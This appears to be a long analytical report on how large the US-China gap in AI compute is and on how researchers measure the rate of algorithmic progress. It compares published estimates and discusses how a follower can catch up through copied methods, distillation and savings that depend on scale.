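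Another limit is the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. RAND reported in 2025 that Chinese companies had stockpiled enough for a few years. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese-made memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine times. Together, these figures put Nvidia's total compute output at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

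The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is less pessimistic about Huawei's output but reaches a similar conclusion. It assumes Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and two million in 2026. Even then, Huawei's total output would have only 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026.

These are ratios of yearly output, whereas R is a ratio of stocks. China's stock includes years of imports, so the present compute gap is much smaller than the gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's output. If imports stopped and American purchases continued, R would rise each year.

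### One large project or many small ones

A country with little compute can still build one large project. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give at least one lab enough compute to match American ones. If the leader's largest project uses a share *a* of its country's compute and the follower's uses a share *b*, then

ratio between projects = national ratio × a / b

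If the United States had 10 times as much compute as China, an American developer using 15% of its country's compute would have only 3.3 times as much as a Chinese developer using 45% of China's.

Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, although the national ratio is nine to one. This implies that the Chinese lab's share of its country's compute is about 2.6 times as large as the American lab's. At g = 3, the fixed-hardware lag is 14 months using the ratio between labs, compared with 24 months using the national ratio.

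The Chinese government could shrink the ratio further by pooling the country's chips. At the end of 2025, China owned 1.5 million H100-equivalents, counting alleged smuggling, compared with OpenAI's 1.7 million. Pooling all of them would have produced a ratio of 1.1 and a lag of about six weeks, but China would have had to shut down every other use of AI. Pooling half would have left a ratio of 2.3 and a lag of nine months.

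China's chips are also spread over many sites. Horinger has a fourteenth of the compute of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. A Chinese project the size of Colossus 2 would need to connect many sites. Training one model across distant data centres is difficult, though CSIS says China is reportedly already doing so.

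Chinese developers are also building larger sites. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a data centre for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips. In its projection for Horinger, Epoch AI counts a 950DT as about half an H100, so DeepSeek's site would have roughly 78,000 H100-equivalents. That is about as much compute as Horinger has now, but it would all serve a single developer.

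American compute can become more concentrated too. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI. The contract gave Anthropic access to almost four times as much compute as Horinger has, without changing the national ratio. Epoch AI estimates that the five American developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's total between them at the end of 2025, so their compute could grow faster than the national stock.

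Comparing five developers with five others, as Pilz and Khan do, captures some of this concentration but can miss a single project that gets far more compute than the rest. The ratio between the largest training runs, which was a little over eight in January 2025 on Epoch AI's trends, may also differ because developers can put different shares of their compute into one run. This ratio is the closest match to what the formula compares when estimating the lag between models. However, developers now disclose so little about their training runs that analysts often have to use the number of chips each side has instead.

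### What these differences do to the lag

Each doubling of R adds only one halving time to the lag, so large disagreements about the ratio turn into smaller disagreements about time.

| What the estimate compares | Source | Ratio | Fixed-hardware lag at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips, ignoring speed | CSIS | 3.1 | 12 months |
| A leading lab on each side | Parrack | 3.5 | 14 months |
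| Memory bandwidth | Pilz and Khan | 6.2 | 20 months |
| Compute by the user's country | Pilz and Khan | 8.1 | 23 months |
| Top five developers on each side | Pilz and Khan | 10 | 25 months |
| Compute by location | Pilz and Khan | 11 | 26 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | Cottier and Bye | 14 | 29 months |

Counting compute by who uses it rather than where it is located changes the estimated lag by about three months, while counting a single lab's compute rather than the national total can change it by ten months. An analyst with time to investigate only one of these questions should probably find out how much compute China's largest project has.

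Pilz and Khan's interval of 6 to 18 for the top five developers translates into a lag of 20 to 32 months if the follower catches up through algorithmic progress alone at g = 3. If the follower's compute also grows fivefold a year, the lag falls to 8 to 13 months. The top of the interval is three times the bottom, so with algorithmic progress alone, the shortest and longest lags differ by exactly a year at g = 3 and would differ by less than six months at g = 10.

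## How the rate of algorithmic progress is measured

Researchers cannot observe the algorithmic rate, g, directly, so they infer it from the training compute, performance and release dates of existing models. Central estimates range from 1.6× to about 60× a year, partly because researchers study different models and partly because they analyse similar data differently.

### A scaling law with a time term

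Later studies keep returning to the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, and tested 25 models themselves. They had all the information they needed for 231 of the models, published between 2012 and 2023. The results show how well each model predicts the next piece of text in a standard collection, such as a set of Wikipedia articles. Researchers call the prediction error the loss.

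A scaling law relates a model's loss to its size and to the amount of text it learned from. Ho and colleagues added the date:

L = E + A e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) / N^α + B e^(−q(Y − Y₀)) / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data were. The other two terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited data. A and B set the size of these errors, while α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The two exponentials make up the time term, in which p and q measure how much the errors shrink each year, at the same N and D, because methods have improved.

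To get g from this, Ho and colleagues worked out how much extra size and data would have had the same effect as better methods. A year of progress divides the model-size error by e^p. A developer using the old methods could get the same reduction by making the model e^(p/α) times as large, and could match a year's progress on the data error with e^(q/β) times as much text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two savings multiply, which gives

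ln g = p / α + q / β

Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and checked how well each one predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a yearly g of 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. When they pooled the ten versions that predicted best, the halving time was 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. Much of the uncertainty therefore comes from the choice of equation, and the interval for any single equation doesn't include it.

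The published interval also changed. In the version of the paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Ho and colleagues gave a halving time of about 8 months, with a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or a g from 1.5 to 64. This is wider than the 95% interval, although a 90% interval should normally be narrower. Anson Ho later explained in his 2026 review for Epoch AI that updated data widened the interval.

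Even the central estimate is hard to check over long periods. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, it implies that better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, but no pair of models in the data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Such a pair probably doesn't exist, because the early model would have needed an enormous amount of compute.

The method came from image recognition, where Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months). In 2020, Hernandez and Brown had retrained 15 well-known models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

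### A line through the cheapest models

Another method estimates progress from the compute and release dates of models, without an equation for how loss depends on model size and data. An analyst picks a capability level, lists the models that have reached it, and keeps each one that used less compute than any earlier model on the list. The analyst then plots the logarithm of the compute of the models kept against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the lowest compute used to reach some level was 10²⁵ FLOP in January 2023 and 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2025, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, so g is the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

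The estimated rate depends heavily on the performance level chosen as the threshold. Epoch AI reports that in image recognition, choosing an easy threshold rather than a hard one could change the estimate by around a factor of ten. Early models could reach an easy threshold with modestly more compute, so better methods appear to have saved little compute. Those models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard threshold, which makes better methods appear to account for nearly all of the progress.

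The measured rate also depends on whose models the analyst includes. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked at the smallest training runs that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Among models from major developers, the compute required fell about 50-fold over the period they studied, which ended in March 2025. When they included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

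When there are only a few models at each capability level, the fitted line can be implausibly steep. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the training compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Analysts deal with this by fitting lines at many levels and taking the median or average, as in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

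### One capability score from many tests

Most tests of AI are useful for only a year or two, because models soon get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Anson Ho wrote with colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets around this by combining 38 tests into one scale. The data are 1,324 scores from 179 models, each of which had taken at least four of the tests. Ho's team assumed that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

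score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

In this formula, c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty and s is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. A computer program finds the values of c, d and s that best fit all the known scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team set d to 0 and s to 1 for WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

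On this scale, GPT-4.5 has a capability of 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a test with a difficulty of 2.09 and a slope of 1, GPT-4.5 would score 50% and GPT-5 about 64%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that the results of enough other models link the tests they did take. Epoch AI uses the same method, with different units, for its Capabilities Index.

The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Some of that rise came from larger training runs, so Ho's team had to separate compute from methods. They assumed that

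c = k × ln T + b

where T is training compute, k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its methods and data. To estimate k they needed models that differed only in compute. They found three suitable families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. Within a family, Meta used the same methods and data at several sizes. The average value of k was 0.168.

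With k fixed, the team could calculate b for every other model whose training compute they could estimate. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because T would not include the compute spent on the larger model. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get a year's improvement from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply training compute by e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six. This is the paper's central estimate of g.

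The estimate ranges from 1× to 50×, mainly because the three model families give different values of k. LLaMA gives a rate of 5× a year, LLaMA 2 gives 4× and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. A low k, like LLaMA 3.1's, means that compute adds little capability. This raises the estimate in two ways, because better methods must explain more of the progress and a developer would need more compute to match each unit of it. Ho's team distrusted the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

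The 6× figure describes the most capable models, whose developers may have relied on size rather than on the most efficient methods. The team therefore made a separate estimate for models at the frontier of algorithmic quality, those with the highest b at the time, and found a rate of 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. This rate is arguably more relevant to a follower, whose lag depends on the least compute that can reach a given level.

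The paper also reports several cross-checks using the same capability scores:

- Including distilled models, which adds a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, lowers the central estimate from 6× to 5×.
- Estimating k from all models at once, instead of within families, gives 2.7× a year for the most capable models and 3.5× at the frontier of algorithmic quality. These figures are probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so k absorbs some of the effect of the methods.
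- Fitting lines through the cheapest models in ten ranges of capability gives a median of 10×, but single lines give anything from 2× to 400×.
- An ordinary regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20×, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×. Compute and methods improved together, so a regression has trouble telling their effects apart.

With the same capability scores, the central estimate therefore ranges from 2.7× to 20× depending on the estimation method. Ho's team had slightly more confidence in the 6× estimate than in the cross-checks, because comparing models within families directly addresses the problem of separating compute from methods. But that estimate is based on twelve models from one company.

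### Estimates from 2026

Mertens and colleagues estimated the rate from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed each model's MMLU-Pro score on its training compute, release period and developer. Between the period ending in September 2023 and the one starting in July 2024, the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 7.5. The midpoints of these periods are about 19 months apart, so the compute needed fell by roughly 3.5× a year. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the factor was 11, or about 4.4× a year.

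These yearly rates are uncertain. Nearly all of the 7.5-fold gain had appeared by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and the regression shows no further gain after that. When Mertens and colleagues used only the 122 models from major developers, the gain over the whole period was about 2.2-fold and not statistically significant. They also excluded reasoning models, because they had no data on how much compute these models use while reasoning.

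The NanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Each record comes with a description of what changed, so outsiders can follow every step, which is rare. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), compared the records with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and found that the compute needed had fallen about 30-fold by 2026, or 1.6× a year. The competition fixes the training data. Gundlach estimates that including better data and better use of data would raise the total to about 300-fold, or 2.2× a year.

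The speedrun avoids most of the guesswork about compute, but its main competition is for models with only 124 million parameters. Some of the winning techniques may not work on larger models. The competition may also miss techniques that mainly help larger models, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence that some savings grow with scale. Contestants also optimize for one narrow task, which could make progress look faster than it is.

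*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a study of whether AI could accelerate its own development, gives the newest figure. It combines four earlier estimates into a rate of about 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. Tadepalli gave half the weight to *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimated about 3× a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half was split equally among the 2024 language-model estimate, the nine-month halving time from image recognition, and an estimate of about 1.1× a year for improvements that help equally at every scale.

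Tadepalli weighted prices so heavily because the study is about how many automated researchers a stock of chips could run. For a rival that has to train its own model, the three training estimates are more relevant. Their equally weighted average, calculated the same way, is about 1.9× a year. The very low estimate pulls this average down a lot, although by design it excludes the savings that matter most in large runs.

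Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI is the best-known attempt to judge all this evidence together. He found that the intervals in the main studies ranged from 1.1× to 300× a year. His best guess is 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, though he says he might give a different answer on another day. His estimate is higher than most published central estimates, partly because he tries to count all training compute and methods, including the later stages of training that most studies barely capture.

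### The estimates side by side

The table gives every rate as a factor per year, with halving times converted to that form. It also includes an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker listed in Ho's review.

| Estimate | Data period | Method | Central value | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (images) | 2012–2019 | Retraining models to match AlexNet | 1.7× | None given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (images) | From 2012 | Scaling law with a time term | 2.5× | 1.4–8× (95%) |
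| Ho and colleagues, first version | 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time term | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS version | 2012–2023 | Scaling law with a time term | About 2.8× | 1.5–64× (90%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | Up to 2025 | Combined capability score, compute effect from model families | 6× | 1–50× |
| Same paper, frontier of algorithmic quality | Up to 2025 | As above | 9× | 3–40× |
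| Same paper, line fits | Up to 2025 | Line through the cheapest models | 10× (median) | 2–400× |
| Same paper, regression | Up to 2025 | Capability on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× (95%) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Up to 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× (95%) |
| MIRI | Up to 2025 | Line through the cheapest models | 60× (weighted mean) | 2–200× (80%), around an overall guess of 20× |
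| *The Price of Progress* | Up to 2025 | Prices of running open models | 3× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Regression with period and developer effects | About 3.5× | None given |
| Gundlach | 2019–2026 | Training records for a small model | 1.6×, or 2.2× with data | None given |
| Tadepalli | Mixed | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI | Mixed | Judgement from a review | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

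Policy documents quote different parts of this range. Barnett gives 3× to 60× a year, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6×. The midpoints of these two ranges imply very different estimates of how long a compute advantage lasts.

### Why the estimates disagree

Leading developers often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have to estimate it. Mertens and colleagues, for example, took the size and training data of 16 models from a website whose figures are themselves estimates. A wrong figure matters less when the analyst studies a longer period. If an analyst compares two equally capable models released a year apart and overstates the later model's compute by a factor of two, the estimated g is half of what it should be. Over four years, the same mistake would lower g by only 16%.

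Comparisons over long periods are difficult because tests quickly stop being useful. Text prediction is an exception because researchers have used the same collections of text for many years, which is one reason Ho and colleagues chose it in 2024. But a developer may care more about whether a model can write working software than about how well it predicts Wikipedia, and these abilities may improve at different rates. The combined capability score covers more useful skills over several years, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability.

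A more serious objection is that the 2024 equation has a single time trend, which implies that all developers have equally good methods on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this is hard to believe, and that the resulting error could make the estimated rate of progress too high or too low.

Developers with better methods may use less data because they can produce a leading model without much of it. Models with small datasets will then do surprisingly well in the records, and data will seem less useful than it is. The fitted β will be too low, which makes progress in using data look too fast, since its rate is q / β. If the developers with the best methods instead collect the most data, the fitted β will be too high and progress will look too slow.

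Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of β is too low. Their fit gives about 0.04, whereas experiments that hold the methods fixed give about 0.37. Taken at face value, this difference means that the 2024 study overstated the rate of progress by a factor of nine. If that correction applied to the whole of ln g, g would fall from 2.7 to about 1.1, which would be barely any progress.

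Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and dates, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 93% when better methods were correlated with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5) and 16.5% when they were correlated with larger ones (0.5). The exact numbers depend on how much Whitfill assumes developers' methods vary, but they show that a moderate correlation can double the estimate or cut it by more than half.

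Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that developers differ a lot in how efficiently they use compute. They estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, while DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently as they did. Even among models from the same developer, those near the top were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Their regression allows for lasting differences between developers, but this does not fully solve Whitfill's problem, because a developer may still choose how much compute to use after seeing how well its latest methods work.

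Estimates of algorithmic progress also miss some or all of the gains from post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned from a large body of text. Post-training includes the practice on difficult problems that produces reasoning models. The 2024 study excludes it by design, and later studies capture only part of it because developers publish little about the compute involved. The gains may be large. Ho's review for Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests.

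A single jump of that size could explain much of the disagreement between older and newer studies. If methods otherwise improved threefold a year, a tenfold jump would raise the average to about 9.5× a year in a two-year study, but only to 3.8× in a ten-year one. An analyst forecasting a rival's progress would then have to decide whether to expect another such jump. Measured by the capability scores, the best models did improve almost twice as quickly after April 2024 as before, although that figure includes the effect of more compute.

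Developers may also tune their models to do well on well-known tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho's team checked for this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by comparing tests on which leading developers had and had not reported results. Models averaged 0.12 capability units higher on the reported tests. At the recent pace of 0.55 units a year, that is less than three months of progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. The check would miss tuning that improved scores on both groups of tests without making models more useful in practice.

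### Why "several times a year" is still plausible

Anson Ho accepts most of these criticisms and describes the evidence as shoddy. He still thinks that severalfold progress each year is likely, because quite different methods point to it, including scaling laws for text prediction, trend lines through the models that reach a given capability with the least compute, and similar work on image recognition. People inside AI companies give similar figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year".

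The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them are not fully independent. Anson Ho worked on the 2024 study, the combined capability score and the 2026 review, and Tadepalli's average reuses earlier estimates. Amodei knows far more about his own company's methods than any outsider does, but he was guessing. Whitfill's objection also applies to almost any estimate based on released models, so several could be wrong in the same direction.

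Individual comparisons help because they need fewer assumptions. For example, Epoch AI compared gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3 and estimated how much more compute older methods would have needed to match the newer model's MMLU score, which gave a rate of 2× to 5× a year. Ho also notes that models had improved over the previous year although training compute had grown little, which is hard to explain unless methods or data were getting better.

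The speedrun's contestants worked on a fixed task with known hardware, so the result cannot come from a hidden link between developers' methods and their choice of compute. If the true rate were only 1.1× a year, a 30-fold saving would have taken more than 35 years instead of seven. Progress on one small model does not establish the rate for large ones, but it makes the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill's objection unlikely.

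Most estimates based on text prediction, image recognition or small experiments fall between 1.6× and 3× a year. Those based on broad tests of recent models are mostly higher, from about 3× to 10×, which fits the idea that better data and post-training have added to the older sources of progress. The evidence for rates well above 10× is much weaker. It consists of trend lines fitted to a few models, a regression that does not separate the effects of compute and methods well, and a result from the LLaMA 3.1 family that Ho's own team distrusts.

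## Why a follower's rate can differ from the leader's

The lag formula uses the same algorithmic rate, g, for both rivals. A follower may improve faster than g because it can learn from a developer that has already reached the level it is aiming for. It may also improve more slowly, because some methods save less compute in small training runs and because finding new methods takes a lot of compute. With a compute ratio of ten and compute growing fivefold a year on both sides, the formula gave a lag of ten months. Training on the leader's outputs could cut that to about five months, while having to discover every method alone would raise it to 17.

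### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. Frontier progress is the efficiency gain that lets the leader reach new capabilities. Suppose a leader trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and a year later a follower matches it with 10²⁵. Catch-up progress was tenfold that year. Frontier progress may have been much slower, because the follower may have saved some of that compute by copying the leader, who had nobody to copy.

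Catch-up progress is also easier to measure than frontier progress. An analyst needs only the release dates, test scores and training compute of existing models. To measure frontier progress, the analyst must estimate how well an old method would have done with far more compute than anyone ever gave it.

A follower's lag depends on catch-up progress, and MIRI's study of December 2025 is the main attempt to measure that progress for recent models. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. At each of a series of thresholds five points apart on the index, it fitted a line through the models that used the least training compute. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year. In a weighted average, which gave little or no weight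 to thresholds with few models, it fell almost 60-fold a year.

The separate lines ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the same threshold with an estimated tenth or so of the compute, but methods had not improved tenfold in that week. The technique also keeps only the model that used the least compute at each level, so models whose compute has been underestimated often set the trend. An early version of the analysis gave 200× a year because of a few such errors.

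Two models from one company give a more believable figure. Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on most tests with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a 40× reduction per year. However, it was a reasoning model that wrote much longer answers, and the extra compute needed to run it offset some of the savings in training.

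MIRI's overall forecast for the next year was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. One critic objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B drove the result, since people in the field widely believe that their developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A follower will always look fast if the leader it is catching up with was inefficient. When MIRI left both models out, the weighted average fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the objection.

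Other criticisms remain. Developers have increasingly tuned their models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data over time. The training figures also leave out the compute that reasoning models use while answering. MIRI thought this omission was minor, because a single task usually costs little compared with what a dangerous actor could spend. The critic thought the omission mattered for most work that people would pay for.

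The two sides ended up with similar estimates. The critic agreed that 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress and predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year, while MIRI predicted 20-fold. At either rate, a follower with no new chips would close a tenfold gap in nine to eleven months, compared with 25 months at g = 3. But those rates combine several ways of catching up, some of which work only if the leader cooperates or at least fails to prevent them.

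### Copying the leader's methods

In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI examined whether a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute could make up the difference. He asked whether each possible advantage favours the developer with less compute, because a trick that both sides can use does not help it catch up.

Scarce compute can make researchers inventive. A developer with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails, and DeepSeek has made well-known efficiency gains this way, including a more compact method for a model to keep track of long texts. But Ho expects developers with more compute to innovate faster, if anything. They can test more ideas, and test them at the sizes that matter. They also pay better. Ho puts the pay of junior research scientists at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google also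 developed many of the most important innovations, including the Transformer-based language model and the reasoning model.

A follower can also copy the leader. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and once one company has shown that something works, others know it is worth the effort. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while Epoch AI speculatively guesses that OpenAI's earlier o1 took ten times as much.

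Copying goes in both directions, though. The leader's staff read followers' papers and can examine any model a follower releases openly. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI, whose combined compute spending in 2025 was less than a tenth of Anthropic's, also spent much more on experiments than on final training runs. They would have had little reason to run those experiments if copying replaced most research. Ho doubts that copied methods come close to making up for a tenfold gap in compute.

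### Training on the leader's outputs

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects its answers, often with the reasoning written out, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The weaker model then doesn't have to find good answers through trial and error, which takes a lot of compute. The leader gains little from distilling a follower's model, so distillation favours the follower in a way that copying methods does not.

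Distillation does not take much data. Ho reports that about 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, distillation cut the training compute needed several-fold on a test of graduate-level science and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. This large difference suggests that distillation saves much more compute on narrow skills than on broad ability.

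Results across many tests are less dramatic. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other techniques, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Human judges preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, although the smaller model does worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge. Neither comparison measures training compute directly. Ho concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

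To see what this does to the lag, suppose that distillation divides the compute a follower needs by m, for any capability the leader has already made available. The follower then faces a compute ratio of R / m, so

lag with distillation = ln(R / m) / (ln g + ln h)

With R = 10, g = 3, h = 5 and m = 3, the lag is 5.3 months instead of 10.2. If the follower gets no new chips, the lag is 13 months instead of 25. At m = 10 the formula gives a lag of zero, which cannot happen because the follower has to wait for the leader to release a model, collect its answers and then train on them.

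The factor m is also a single saving, whereas g is a rate that compounds every year. If followers started distilling during the two years that a study covers, and m rose from 1 to 3, distillation would have multiplied the measured yearly rate by 1.7. Projecting that rate forward would mean assuming that followers get another threefold saving every two years. Taking g from MIRI's data and also dividing R by three would count distillation twice.

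If the follower's model is too small, it performs much worse than the leader's. R1 scored 71.5% on the science test, while the distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and the one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A developer that wants a model to reason well in many settings also has to let it practise on problems by itself, which takes compute and suitable problems. The leader can also cut off the answers the follower trains on by keeping its best models for its own staff or selected customers.

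### The accusations against Chinese developers

US companies and officials say that Chinese developers have been distilling American models on a large scale. In a February 2026 memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy them, according to Yusuf Mahmood's testimony to a US House committee. Anthropic made similar accusations, and in April the White House did the same, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

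That September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, and that this has significantly shortened their development times and reduced their costs.

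Going by Ho's figures, billions of tokens would be enough to matter. But the agencies don't estimate how much time or compute the companies saved, which an analyst would need to put a value on m. The list of models from which DeepSeek allegedly took data for R1 and V3 also confusingly includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released about seven months after the original R1. Data from GPT-5 could have helped only with later versions.

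China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless". *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports another explanation, that a shortage of chips forced Chinese developers to become more efficient. Language models use a mechanism called attention to relate each piece of a text to all the others, and the computation this takes grows steeply as texts get longer. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had found ways to make these calculations about ten times simpler.

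China's progress could come from both distillation and more efficient methods, but the two have different consequences for the lag. American developers can adopt a more efficient form of attention as soon as they understand it, and it then helps both sides. Attention is also only part of the work of training, so a tenfold reduction in its compute reduces the total by less than ten times. American companies could lengthen the lag by controlling access to their models if distillation explains most of China's progress, but such controls would do little if efficient methods explain it.

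### Savings that grow with the size of the run

A follower's training runs are usually smaller than the leader's, and some methods work better in large runs. The clearest evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compares the Transformer with the older LSTM.

As compute rose 30-fold in those experiments, the Transformer's saving rose about fourfold, from 6.3 to 26. If the saving follows a straight line on a logarithmic graph, it grows 2.6-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. (The curves the researchers fitted to all their runs imply 2.4.) A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore get a saving 2.6 times smaller from the same innovation.

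Suppose a new method with this property cuts the compute the leader needs by a factor of ten. Under the simple formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could adopt the method and match the leader's previous model at once. But this method cuts the follower's compute needs by a factor of only 3.8, so the follower must still make up the remaining factor of 2.6. That takes about four months if its effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, or ten months if it gets no new chips and methods otherwise improve threefold a year.

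Scale also affects how analysts should read past rates of progress. The researchers considered a series of mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. The models all use the same design, but each gets more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to rise 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Some measured "algorithmic progress" may therefore come from giving old inventions more compute, and a follower whose compute is not growing would not get that progress.

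*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates from the LSTM experiments and their extrapolation that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers at the growing frontier of compute. For a developer stuck at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold. The compute needed for a given result would therefore halve about every seven months at the frontier and every 13 months for the stuck developer. A follower with no new chips would close a tenfold gap in 23 months at the faster rate and 43 at the slower one, so a chip embargo might hold a rival back for much longer than the usual rates suggest.

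These conclusions come from experiments on small models, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The researchers extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute, as Ho's earlier review for Epoch AI points out. Over that range, a small error in the slope produces a large error in the estimated gain. When the researchers changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, their estimate of the total gain went from 3,360-fold to as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold. They also had little earlier work to guide them in tuning large LSTMs, and better tuning might have narrowed the difference between the slopes.

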